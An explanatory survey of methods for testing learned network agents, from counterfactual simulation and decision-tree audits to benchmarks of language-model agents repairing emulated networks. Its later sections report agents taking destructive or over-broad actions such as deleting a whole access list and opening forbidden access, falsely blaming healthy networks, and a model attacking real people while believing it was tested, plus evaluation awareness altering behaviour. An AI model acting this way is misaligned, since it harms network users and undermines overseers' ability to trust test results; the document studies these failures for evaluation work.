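Even a detailed trace can mislead, as video streaming shows. A player downloads a film in chunks of a few seconds and picks a quality for each chunk. The trace records the speed of each download, and the usual simulator assumes that a different player would have got the same speed. But a connection takes time to reach full speed, and a small chunk may finish downloading before it does. Suppose a player picks low quality and downloads a 4-megabit chunk at 2 Mbit/s, which takes two seconds. The simulator predicts that a 12-megabit chunk would take six seconds, but on the real path the longer download might average 4 Mbit/s and take only three. The simulator would then predict stalls for a player that picks higher quality, even though its video would have played smoothly.

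Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, drop the assumption that the trace stays the same. They model each step *t* with two equations:

speed(*t*) = F(action(*t*), conditions(*t*))

state(*t*+1) = G(state(*t*), speed(*t*), action(*t*)).

The state is what the simulator tracks, such as the seconds of video in the player's buffer. The conditions are everything about the network path that isn't in the log, such as capacity and the number of competing connections. In the model, the player's action can change the speed but not the conditions, and a few hidden factors must account for most of the variation in speed.

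Ordinary logs are not generally enough to learn F and the hidden conditions, so the method needs data from a randomised trial, in which chance decides which policy serves each user. In an invented example, one player always picks low quality and averages 2 Mbit/s, while another always picks high quality and averages 3. If the site assigned viewers at random, the two groups had the same mix of good and bad connections, so the choice of quality must have caused the difference. In the simplest version of the model, high quality multiplies the speed by 1.5, so a session that ran at 1.6 Mbit/s in low quality would have run at 2.4 in high quality. If viewers had chosen their own player, those with fast connections might have preferred high quality, and the factor of 1.5 would not reliably measure the effect of quality on speed.

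CausalSim extends this idea with neural networks:

1. The operator runs a randomised trial of several existing policies and records actions, speeds and states.
2. One neural network, the extractor, estimates the hidden conditions at each step from the action and the speed.
3. Another, the discriminator, tries to guess from this estimate which policy was running. In a randomised trial the true conditions are alike under all policies, so a successful guess means that the estimate still contains traces of the policy.
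4. A predictor calculates the next state from the present state, the action and the estimated conditions.
5. To simulate a new agent on a recorded session, the analyst keeps the estimated conditions, substitutes the new agent's actions and calculates the session again step by step.

Training the extractor minimises

prediction error − κ × discriminator's error,

where κ sets how strongly the training penalises an estimate that gives the policy away.

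Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on data from Puffer, a research site that streams live television and randomly assigns viewers to different quality-picking algorithms. The data covered more than 230,000 sessions and 56 million chunks from July 2020 to June 2021. For three of the five algorithms, one at a time, they hid the algorithm's data and used data from the others to predict what share of the time its viewers would spend waiting for a stalled video. CausalSim's predictions were off by 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for conventional replay. A neural network that learned from the same logs without the causal correction was off by 29% to 187%, so a more flexible model does not by itself correct for biased data. In about 30% of the comparisons, mostly between algorithms that behave alike, the uncorrected neural network predicted buffer levels slightly better than CausalSim.

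The researchers then used CausalSim to repair BOLA1, an algorithm that had stalled 82% more than a rival called BBA, and simulated more than 150 variants in two days. CausalSim predicted that one retuned variant would stall less than BBA, while conventional replay predicted that it would stall 34% more. On the live site, BBA stalled 43% more than the new variant. CausalSim had predicted 58%, though for viewers from the earlier period. An operator relying on replay would therefore have rejected the controller that stalled less. The test covered only one variant on slow connections, and the data on picture quality were still too noisy to separate the two algorithms.

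CausalSim works only if the agent's actions don't affect the hidden conditions. A computing job is the same size whichever server gets it, so the method suits an agent that assigns jobs to servers. In a simulation with eight unequal servers, CausalSim's median error in predicting processing times was 24%, against 124% for the ordinary neural network. Alomar and colleagues point out that routing breaks the assumption, because moving a video to another path changes the conditions it meets. CausalSim therefore couldn't settle the choice between paths A and B. For an agent that divides radio capacity, the hidden condition would be customers' demand, and the assumption would hold only if poor service didn't drive customers away.

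The randomised trial also has a drawback, because every policy in it acts on real users and the policies have to differ enough to be informative. The proof behind the method requires at least as many policies as the number of actions times the number of hidden factors, so six quality levels and two factors would require 12 policies. The neural-network version can work with fewer, as it did on Puffer, but then the proof no longer guarantees the result. An operator who can't run such a trial should at least not treat a simulator fitted to old logs, or a digital twin built from them, as independent evidence about a new agent.

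### Rules that work by accident

An agent can also learn a shortcut, even from a log in which every action is fairly represented. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the researchers moved the stars and moons around.

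The standard test in machine learning can't expose a shortcut, meaning a rule that relies on an accident in the data. Developers set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part they set aside. Any accident in the data appears in both parts, so a shortcut scores as high as the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues add that simply enlarging a dataset doesn't remove its shortcuts.

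Most of the evidence on shortcuts in networking concerns classifiers, which label traffic (as harmless or malicious, for example) but take no action themselves. It is relevant to network agents because they use these labels to make decisions. If a security agent isolates hosts based on a classifier's labels, it will isolate the wrong hosts whenever the classifier's shortcut fails.

### Turning a model into a tree

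One way to find a shortcut is to translate the model into a form that an engineer can read. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee, which extracts a decision tree from any trained model. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether a packet is longer than 1,000 bytes, that ends in a decision. The tool doesn't look inside the model and needs only its answers and a dataset, preferably the one the developers trained it on. With the settings that Jacobs and colleagues suggest as a start, it works as follows:

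1. Run the model on the dataset and record its answers.
2. Draw 30% of the cases at random and fit a tree to most of them, with the model's answers as the target.
3. Find the remaining cases in which the tree and the model disagree, add them to the data again so that they weigh more, and fit a new tree. Do this 50 times.
4. Keep the tree that agrees best with the model, and cut it back to the ten branches that cover the most cases.
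5. Repeat the whole procedure ten times and choose the tree that agrees best with the other nine.

The agreement between tree and model is the tree's fidelity. For classifiers, Trustee measures it with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that raise an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Fidelity is an F1 score that compares the tree's answers with the model's rather than with the truth, so a tree with a fidelity of 1 reproduces all of the model's answers, including the wrong ones. For models that output a number, the tool uses R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the tree reproduces.

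Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to seven published models and found a problem or a likely problem in every one. One model detected traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's connection, with almost perfect accuracy. The decision tree that matched it had only three checks, each on a single byte near the start of the data. The model had learned to use a difference in how the files were recorded. About 90% of the VPN samples lacked a header that all the other samples had, so the same byte position held a protocol number in those samples and part of a network card's address in the rest.

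Another model had a perfect score for detecting Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak the contents of its memory, but the test data contained only three Heartbleed samples. By the exact formula for clean records, detecting three out of three is compatible with missing up to 63% of attacks. In the tree, a single check on the size of the server's largest reply separated the attacks from everything else. A related feature, the total time between the server's packets, separated them almost as well, because the attacker in the recordings never closed the connection between attempts. Jacobs and colleagues made 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, closing the connection each time, and the model detected none of them.

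A third model read 4,480 bits of each connection to detect several kinds of attack. Its tree began with the time to live, a counter that the sender sets in every packet, usually to 64 or 128, and that each router lowers by one. In the training data, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the model could use the counter to tell them apart. The researchers then recorded real traffic on a university campus, where the model's average F1 score fell from 0.999 to 0.282. It missed all 1,344 attempts to overload a server. The labels for the campus traffic came from a conventional rule-based detector, which also makes mistakes, but these are unlikely to explain so large a drop.

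Much of the same team later extended the count in a January 2025 editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues report that none of nine models from eight papers would perform well outside its training environment, and they trace every case to the data. Seven of the nine are the models from the Trustee study. The selection was informal and included only work with published code and data, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. But it shows that a near-perfect score in a well-known paper is weak evidence that a model will work on another network.

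### When a faithful tree leaves things out

The VPN model also revealed a weakness of the method. Its tree had a fidelity of 1, so changing the three bytes in the tree should have ruined the model's accuracy. When Jacobs and colleagues changed them, the F1 score stayed at 0.955. The model could use many other shortcuts, and the score dropped to 0.398 only after the researchers randomised the first 128 bytes. As long as all the shortcuts give the same answer, a tree needs only one of them to match the model. Fidelity therefore measures agreement on the data at hand, and an auditor who finds a suspicious feature should also change it and check whether the model's decisions change.

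A full tree can also be too large to read. The one for the Heartbleed model had 899 nodes, and the readable version kept just three branches. Cutting branches lowers fidelity, and because Trustee keeps those that cover the most cases, a rule that affects only a few rural cells could be among the first removed. The trees also vary from run to run. When the researchers ran Trustee 50 times without its last step, most trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others only about 80% of the time.

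### Collecting the data again

The obvious remedy for a shortcut is to delete the feature it relies on. A slower one is to find out how the shortcut got into the data and collect new data without it. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares the two. The researchers built netUnicorn, a platform that lets a researcher describe an experiment once and run it on many machines and networks. They trained classifiers to recognise attackers who try one password after another on a web server. They generated the training data on a campus network with more than 40 small computers in libraries, dormitories and cafeterias, and tested the classifiers on traffic between three commercial clouds. They trained four types of model each time, and the table gives the range of their F1 scores.

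| Training data | F1 on the campus | F1 in the clouds | Top of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 | Time to live |
| Second: more varied machines | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 | Server's first window size |
| Third: changed attack, more varied harmless traffic | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 | Average size of the client's data segments |

After the first collection, the trees Trustee produced for all four models began by checking whether the time to live was 63 or less. The cause was the campus network's flat layout. Packets from different buildings pass through the same number of routers, so nearly all the harmless machines had the same value. In the clouds, harmless traffic arrived with other values, and the models labelled it as an attack. A security agent relying on such a model might cut off a branch office only because its packets had crossed a few more routers.

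For the second collection, the researchers used a more varied mix of machines. The window size then replaced the time to live at the top of the tree. The window size is the amount of data the server can accept, as stated in its first packet. It can reflect how busy the server is, but it should be only weakly related to whether a visitor is an attacker. For the third collection, the researchers made the attack program open a new connection for every password, which slowed it down, and increased both the amount and the variety of harmless traffic. The trees now began with features that make sense for repeated password guesses, such as the size of the data the client sends.

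The scores on campus data fell while the scores in the clouds rose, so an operator who saw only the campus figures would have preferred the first version, which was the worst of the three in practice. Quicker remedies did less well. Deleting the time to live from the first dataset gave cloud scores between 0.55 and 0.87, depending on the model, and doubling the amount of data without changing how it was collected gave 0.51 to 0.57. The third collection changed several things at once, so removing the window-size shortcut may not explain the whole gain. The models also did not become general detectors of password guessing. When the attacker switched to another program for the same attack, the average score fell to about 0.85, and it recovered to 0.93 after the researchers added that program's traffic to the training data.

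Beltiukov and colleagues also tried LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools that explain one decision at a time. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single input, and SHAP divides the credit for a decision among the input features. Both ranked the time to live first in all 100 sampled decisions. This was a strong hint of a shortcut, but unlike the tree, it didn't show whether the models relied on the feature almost alone or combined it sensibly with others. Such local explanations can also miss a shortcut altogether. If a shortcut decides 1% of cases, a random sample of 100 decisions has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

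### What carries over to controllers

Unlike a classifier, which gives one right or wrong answer per input, a learned controller makes a sequence of decisions. Each decision affects the next observation, and a bad one may do no harm or a great deal. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapts tree extraction to such controllers in a framework called Metis, and tests it on Pensieve, a reinforcement-learning controller that picks video quality, and on AuTO, which schedules traffic in data centres.

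Metis first records what the controller does in the situations it actually reaches. A tree that imitates it imperfectly will sooner or later drift into situations that the controller never met, so Metis lets the controller take over there, records its choices and fits the tree again. It also gives more weight to situations in which a mistake is expensive. The chance of including a recorded situation *s* in the tree's training data is proportional to

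V(*s*) − the lowest Q(*s*, *a*) over all actions *a*,

where V(*s*) is the total future reward that the controller can expect from *s*, and Q(*s*, *a*) is what it can expect if it takes action *a* first. The difference is the cost of the worst possible choice. It is large when the buffer is almost empty, because a big chunk would then freeze the picture, and small when there is plenty of video in reserve.

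With 200 end points, the tree delivered a quality of service within 0.6% of Pensieve's, and the tree for AuTO came within 2% of the original. These figures compare average performance and don't measure fidelity, which is how often the tree and the controller make the same decision. Two policies can earn the same reward while neglecting different users, so an auditor also needs to measure fidelity separately for each group and for rare conditions.

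Pensieve had a systematic fault. It could choose among six qualities, from 300 to 4,300 kbit/s, but almost never chose 1,200 or 2,850. This was surprising because both are in the middle of the range, so Meng and colleagues tested it on links with a fixed speed. On a 3,000 kbit/s link, the best choice is always 2,850. Pensieve chose it 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300, while three simple hand-written controllers settled on 2,850. The researchers suspect that four actions earned fairly good rewards early in training, so training kept reinforcing them and the agent stopped choosing the other two.

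Counting how often the controller took each action was enough to reveal this fault, and an operator can do the same with any controller that has a limited set of actions. Changing the reward and retraining Pensieve to fix it would have taken hours or days, with no guarantee of success. Meng and colleagues instead raised the share of the two missing qualities in the tree's training data to about 1% each and refitted the tree, which takes less than 40 seconds. The new tree beat the original controller by about 1% on average. An operator can also run the tree in place of the neural network, so that the explanation matches the agent exactly.

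The tree also showed that Pensieve, unlike existing methods, relied heavily on the quality of the previous chunk. When the researchers gave that feature a more direct role in the neural network and retrained it, the quality of service on test data rose by 5.1%, which suggests that the feature was useful. An unexpected feature could also be a shortcut, so it is worth running another experiment to find out.

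A tree is a poor fit for a controller that plans routes across a whole network, because the input is a map of links and demands. For such a controller, Metis gives each pairing of a route with a link a weight between 0 and 1, and searches for the smallest total weight that keeps the controller's decisions nearly unchanged. The pairings that keep a high weight are the ones that matter to the decisions. When Meng and colleagues used a neural network called RouteNet to choose routes, most of the top pairings reflected a shorter path or a way around congestion, which are the reasons an engineer would hope to find.

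Meng and colleagues tested Metis on networks with fewer than ten layers, and they don't know whether it works for much deeper ones. A tree also can't faithfully represent a controller with an internal memory, because that controller may act differently on two identical observations depending on what came before.

### Explaining agents that defend or attack networks

Security agents have received less of this scrutiny. *DeepXplain* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely applied explanation methods to reinforcement-learning agents for cyber defence, which makes the agents hard to validate. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) fitted a tree to an agent that responds to intrusions. The agent uses a graph neural network, which applies the same general rules to any arrangement of machines. The tree could not fully represent the agent's policy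 because its checks referred to particular machines in one network. For example, the tree might show that the agent isolates server 7 after a certain alert, when the real rule applies to any server with certain connections.

Other researchers look at the agent while it is still learning. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained agents to attack simulated company networks and tracked how the agents' estimates of each action's value changed and which past experiences they learned from most. A common technique replays the most surprising experiences more often to speed up learning. In large networks it sometimes made learning worse, and the total reward did not reveal the problem. The same measurements can show an agent settling on a narrow set of actions too early, which is the explanation Meng and colleagues give for Pensieve's missing qualities. Goel and colleagues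 expect their method to work for defending agents too, but they tested it only on attackers in simulation. The method also requires access to the training process, which an operator who buys a finished agent rarely has.

All the explanations so far inform a person but do not restrict what the agent does. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises most explanation methods in security for this. Its design makes interpretability part of the training objective and uses it to decide whether the agent may carry out an action. This could stop some actions that nobody can explain. But because training also optimises the explanation, an operator would still have to change the inputs it cites to check that they drive the decision.

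## Testing language-model agents in emulated networks

Extracting a decision tree works for an agent with a fixed list of inputs and actions. A language-model agent that configures routers reads free text and can type almost any command, so a tester learns more by giving it a task on a test network and recording what it does. Comparing the agent's final configuration with one written by an expert is the simplest way to grade the task, but it is a weak test.

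One problem is that many different configurations produce the same behaviour. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) graded agents both on how closely their changes matched a reference configuration and on whether the network then did what the task required. When Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, reasoned at length before acting, its pass rate rose from 23% to 42%, while its similarity to the reference stayed at 0.68. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the pass rate rose from 66% to 79%, and the similarity fell slightly.

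Nearly identical configurations can also behave very differently. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) broke 231 test networks by changing an average of 0.4% of the configuration lines. In the worst case, this violated half of the network's requirements. In *NetAgentBench*, Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026) add that a correctly written command may fail because of the router's current state. For example, a router can't run OSPF, a common routing protocol, on an interface that has no address yet. Published reference answers may also end up in a language model's training data.

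An emulated network runs real router software on ordinary computers, with virtual hardware and cables. The agent issues a command, the routers accept or reject it and exchange new routes, and the agent reads the result before deciding what to do next. The tester can then check whether the right machines can reach each other, whether traffic follows the operator's rules on paths and access, and whether anything has stopped working. Simulation is an alternative that needs less computing power. A program such as Batfish uses the configuration files to calculate where traffic would go. It can handle larger networks, but it doesn't run the routers' own software.

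### One repair from start to finish

The fault in the task below comes from Protogeros and colleagues' library of 27 faults. The agent's tools come from a later study by members of the same group, *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026). The network and the agent's choices are invented.

A branch office's router has an access list, a set of rules that the router checks in order until one matches. The list lets the office reach four services (mail, web, files and telephony) and blocks it from reaching the payments database and the security cameras. The healthy network meets all six of these requirements.

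1. The fault: the tester inserts a rule at the top of the list that blocks everything, and confirms that the office can no longer reach the four services. The two prohibitions still hold, because nothing gets through.
2. The tools: the agent can list the routers, read their configurations, see a map of the network and see which requirements are violated. It can also edit a configuration, run a verifier, undo its edits back to the last successful verification, and submit its work. It has 30 steps.
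3. The agent's steps: it reads the four violated requirements, opens the router's configuration, finds the access list, deletes the whole list and submits.
4. The repair check: the office can reach all four services again, so the fault is gone.
5. The side-effect check: the tester goes through the requirements that held before the repair. The office can now reach the payments database and the cameras, so the agent has broken both prohibitions.

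An agent that deleted only the top rule would have passed both checks. A tester who tried only the four services couldn't tell the two repairs apart. The office staff wouldn't notice the difference either, because people rarely report having too much access.

Protogeros and colleagues measure the two results with

fix score = repaired / (repaired + still broken + newly broken)

regression rate = newly broken / (repaired + still broken + newly broken).

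The careless repair has a fix score of 4/6 = 0.67 and a regression rate of 2/6 = 0.33, while the careful one has a fix score of 1 and a regression rate of 0. But the regression rate depends on the size of the original fault. If the fault had violated 100 requirements and the agent had repaired them all, the same two broken prohibitions would give a rate of only 0.02. A tester should therefore also report how many services the agent broke, and which ones.

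The side-effect check is only as reliable as its list of requirements. Protogeros and colleagues derive theirs automatically from the healthy network, with an average of 12,700 per scenario. Each requirement is that traffic from a router can reach a destination, can't reach it, passes through a certain point or splits across several paths. An operator can do the same with the last known good configuration, although any mistakes in it will also become requirements.

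### NetConfArena

Liu and colleagues wrote hidden tests for each task's stated goals. They tested for unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly forbade it, and they acknowledge that an agent could pass every test while leaking routes or cutting off machines outside the task. Their pass rates are therefore an upper limit on the share of runs that completed the task without causing harm.

The benchmark has 96 task templates based on vendors' manuals, public tutorials and lab exercises. Filling each template with five sets of names, addresses and settings gives 480 task instances. Liu and colleagues ran four models on every instance, with and without extended reasoning, for 3,840 runs. The agent has 20 turns, in which it can read and change configurations, run diagnostic commands, wait and submit.

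| Model | Passed without extended reasoning | Passed with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.6% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 73.8% |

Extended reasoning made the strongest model worse. In 7.9% of runs with extended reasoning, the model submitted without trying to configure anything, typically after it had sent several actions at once and received an error message. Without extended reasoning, the model configured the network correctly in 85.2% of runs but correctly declared the task finished in only 73.1%. In 12% of runs, it ran out of turns even though the network was already correct. On a live network, such an agent might keep making unnecessary changes.

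Liu and colleagues describe four kinds of failure:

- Missing knowledge: an agent that had to summarise routes in one protocol used a workaround from another, which also disturbed settings that the task required.
- Hesitation: an agent kept checking the state of its connections and never finished setting them up.
- Giving up: an agent submitted after one malformed action.
- Ignoring the specification: an agent replaced the addresses in the task with a scheme of its own. The configuration made sense, but it was for a different network.

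An agent can easily undo one goal while working on another, as happened in one successful run. The agent had to steer traffic for one group of addresses away from a link and make another group unreachable from one particular router. It added a rule that made the link count as longer for the first group's traffic, and later added a rule for the second group on the same link. The router replaced the first rule with the second without an error message. The agent noticed only because it went back to check the first goal. It then moved the second rule to another router and retested all its goals before submitting on its nineteenth turn.

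### Failures that take many turns

Twabi and colleagues built NetAgentBench as a set of finite-state machines, which model a system as a limited number of states with fixed rules for moving between them. The emulated network starts in a stable state. A configuration command moves it to a pending state while the routers exchange information, and within a time limit it reaches either a new stable state or an error. The benchmark waits for one of these outcomes before continuing, so it doesn't count a network that is still settling as a failed repair. Twabi and colleagues prove that the same commands on the same task always get the same score, so differences between runs come from the agent. The proof assumes that the tester can observe everything relevant and that each command has a predictable result.

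After a successful run, the benchmark enters the agent's commands a second time and checks the network again. Automation systems often reapply configurations, and some commands that are harmless the first time can cause problems when repeated. For example, an agent may configure a router by turning off OSPF messages on all interfaces and then turning them back on for one. This causes no trouble on a new router, but on a working one it briefly stops OSPF messages on a live connection, and the neighbouring router may drop the link.

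The researchers tested four models on five tasks, with up to 100 turns and 30 minutes per run. GPT-5 succeeded in 24% of its runs, Qwen3-Coder-30B in 12%, Llama 3.3 in 6.7% and Qwen3-Coder-Next in 5.3%. GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of runs on the easiest task, a four-router network, but only 13% on the OSPF tasks and 17% on tasks with BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes. These percentages are consistent with 15 runs per task, although the paper also mentions 25. With 15 runs, an observed success rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about a third to four-fifths.

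The benchmark also counts what Twabi and colleagues call meltdowns. A run counts as one if the agent does any of the following:

- repeats the same command at least four times in a row
- issues three or more destructive commands within five
- spends more than 25 turns with almost nothing achieved
- runs ten diagnostic commands in a row without changing anything
- submits work that is mostly unfinished.

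GPT-5 had the highest meltdown rate, 39%, mostly because it issued runs of destructive commands on the harder tasks. Llama 3.3 had the lowest, 21%, but it gave up after an average of 3.6 turns, which left little time for a meltdown. On the OSPF tasks, all four models got about a quarter of the required properties working and then started to undo their progress. A single-answer test can't detect this because the agent has no earlier work to damage.

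### Repairs with and without a verifier

Asadli and colleagues measured harm to working services more directly. They used 231 broken networks from Protogeros and colleagues, each with 20 to 754 nodes and up to eight faults, and simulated them because of their size. They compared models that gave a single answer with agents that could look things up and edit in steps, then let some of the agents run the verifier during the repair. The table shows the averages for GPT-5 mini.

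| Setup | Fix score | Regression rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
| Agent, 30 steps, no verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% | $0.091 |
| Agent, 30 steps, with verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% | $0.049 |

Working in steps cut regressions by two-thirds, and the verifier cut most of what remained. The verifier also lowered the repair score, possibly because it made the agent more cautious. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the repair score rose from 18.6% to 20.0% and regressions fell from 5.6% to 2.9%. Both agents checked their work with the same program that later graded it, so an operator whose list of requirements has gaps should expect a smaller benefit.

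The most effective model is not always the safest. Protogeros and colleagues asked nine models for single answers, and GPT-5.2 had the highest fix score, 57.8%. It fully repaired 25.5% of the networks without breaking anything, but its regression rate was 8.6%, compared with 5.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1. Claude 4.5 Opus fully repaired almost as many networks (24.3%) with a regression rate of 3.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest regression rate, 2.0%, but it repaired almost nothing, so a regression rate means little without the fix score.

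These benchmark results all predate the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. NetAgentBench's results are the most dated, since GPT-5 came out in 2025 and Llama 3.3 in 2024. Current agents can probably complete many more of these tasks, but given the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, they may not also do less damage. An operator should therefore repeat the side-effect checks whenever it changes the model.

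### Choosing tasks and reading the results by group

A public benchmark rarely resembles a particular operator's network. Of NetConfArena's 96 templates, 41 concern BGP and 31 concern MPLS (a technique that forwards traffic by labels). Only four cover RIP (an older routing protocol), six cover tunnels between networks, and one covers routes that engineers enter by hand. An agent that failed every task in these last three groups and passed all the others would still score 89%.

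It is better to start from an inventory of the network, including its vendors, software versions, topologies, protocols and past faults. Testing every combination is usually impossible, but covering every pair is often manageable. Four vendors, five topologies and six protocols make 120 combinations, but 30 well-chosen tasks include every pair at least once. Protogeros and colleagues did this with 27 fault types, which form 351 pairs. They covered every feasible pair with 50 sets of two to eight faults, added each fault on its own, and ran every set on a small, a medium and a large network.

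The telemetry should vary too, because older sites often provide less of it. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) offers 640 emulated incidents in which the tester can withhold newer kinds of measurement. The benchmark grades only the diagnosis, so an operator would have to add its own checks on repairs.

Rare equipment is the hardest to include. In *FaulT-Bench*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five networks from public lab exercises using open-source routing software, and they note that it has no exact equivalents for vendors' commands. Such a test can show that an agent understands routing but not that it knows a vendor's commands. NetConfArena runs a vendor's own software, but none of its networks mix vendors. To test an agent on rare equipment, an operator may need a software image from the vendor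 or a spare router in a lab.

Some test tasks should have no fault to find. Tseng and colleagues gave three agents 72 tickets that reported problems on healthy networks. The agents had scored an average of 0.93 out of 1 on real faults, but they blamed something in 11% to 24% of the healthy cases they answered. They usually disproved the reported symptom, then kept looking until they found a harmless oddity to blame. The agent with the most troubleshooting guides did worst. If such an agent could also make repairs, it would be changing a working network.

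An operator should report success and regression rates for each vendor, topology and protocol, along with the number of tasks behind each rate. NetConfArena has only one template for hand-entered routes, with five instances that are all variations on a single task, so an agent that passes all five could still have a failure rate of 45% or more. Testing several variations is still useful because, for the typical model setting, more than half of the variation in scores was between instances of the same template. A single instance is therefore a poor measure of performance on the whole template.

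A low success rate on one vendor's equipment can mean that the agent handles that equipment badly or that the tasks were harder. To find out which, the tester can build the same topology with the same fault on two vendors' equipment and compare the agent's results.

### The GSMA testbed

The GSMA, the association of mobile network operators, has launched a shared testbed with the company NetoAI. GSMA members can use it to compare ten language models on telecom tasks and try four ready-made agents for network planning, capacity management, fault troubleshooting and overall network management. Operators can therefore test agents outside a supplier's own demonstration.

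The testbed is open only to members, and the launch announcement gives no success rates and mentions no checks for side effects. The announcement describes the planning, capacity and troubleshooting agents mostly as proposing or recommending actions, so good results would be evidence of how well they advise rather than how well they make changes unsupervised. A member could learn more by bringing faults from its own network and asking what each proposed repair would break.

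### What a test in an emulator can miss

Emulated networks are small. NetConfArena uses only small topologies, and the largest network in Tseng and colleagues' benchmark has 32 devices. In Protogeros and colleagues' simulations, the models' performance fell steadily as the networks grew, so success rates from small emulated networks probably overstate how well models would perform on a national operator's network.

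NetConfArena doesn't measure delay, congestion or short-lived routing problems, and most benchmarks check only the final state of the network. An agent that cuts off a region for 40 seconds and then restores it would pass such a check. A tester can detect the outage by sending test traffic throughout the run and counting lost packets, although an outage in an emulator may be shorter or longer than the same outage on real equipment.

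Another risk is that the models have seen the tasks before. Researchers publish their benchmarks, and NetConfArena's tasks come partly from public tutorials. Changing the names and addresses in a task makes memorised commands less useful, but as Liu and colleagues point out, it doesn't create a new kind of problem. An operator can avoid this risk by keeping a private set of tasks based on its own past incidents.

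Some recent models state during a test that they believe they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute investigated a security test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

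Good behaviour is harder to interpret because the agent may know it is being tested. In Anthropic's audit of the later Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how this changed the model's behaviour. An emulated network with machines called "pc1" and "router4" is easy to recognise as a test. Realistic names and background traffic make it less obvious. Running the agent in shadow mode, where it receives live data but its decisions are not carried out, can show whether it makes the same choices on the real network.

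## Testing for biased reasoning with paired inputs

An agent can pass every test in an emulator and still base some decisions on irrelevant details. A report that 20% of a cell's resource blocks are free contains the same information as a report that 80% are in use, so the agent should respond to both the same way. To check this, a tester writes two inputs that differ only in one irrelevant detail, gives both to the agent and counts how often the decision changes. The tester doesn't need to know the right decision, only that it is the same for both inputs, so the method also works for tasks such as dividing capacity, where experts may disagree about the best answer.

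### Building the pairs

The pairs below are for an agent that decides whether a slice should get extra capacity. The framing example comes from the tutorial by Chergui and colleagues.

| Effect | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | "20% of resource blocks are free" | "80% of resource blocks are in use" |
| Order and recency | The interference alarm comes first in the log | The same alarm, with the same timestamp, comes last |
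| Authority | A congestion report carries the equipment vendor's name | The same report carries the name of a little-known supplier |
| Anchoring | The negotiation opens with a proposal of 20 blocks | It opens with a proposal of 60 blocks |
| Conformity | The agent decides alone | The agent first reads that another agent would refuse |

The hardest part is making sure the difference between the paired inputs is irrelevant. If the tester changes the alarm's timestamp as well as its position, the alarm becomes newer, and a newer alarm may deserve more weight. A vendor's name is relevant if that vendor's reports have been more accurate in the past. Another agent's opinion is relevant if that agent has seen data that the first one hasn't.

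*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) separates bias from reasonable use of information by presenting the same number once as the output of a random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable source. A model should ignore the random number but can reasonably use the other. In another of the paper's experiments, advice from someone who had studied the case moved every model's judgement by more than 5 percentage points, which is not a fault. A tester can similarly tell the agent that a script drew the opening proposal at random.

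Some useful pairs have no counterpart in psychology. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same alerts either ordered by time or grouped by component, and the same map of the system either as a bulleted list or in JSON. They varied the layout so that their results wouldn't depend on one format, but an operator can also compare an agent's decisions between layouts. *CogBias* (2026) gives an example of an order effect, in which a model's preference between two products flips depending on which is listed first. A network tester could check for this effect by listing two possible repairs in both orders.

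Testers can find a bias with the fewest tests by using borderline requests, because wording is unlikely to change the decision on an obviously justified one. But results from borderline requests exaggerate how often the bias would affect ordinary traffic, so testers should report them separately from results for typical requests.

### Repeating the same input

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent may approve a request on one run and refuse the same request on the next. A tester who runs each version of a paired input only once will mistake some of this variation for bias.

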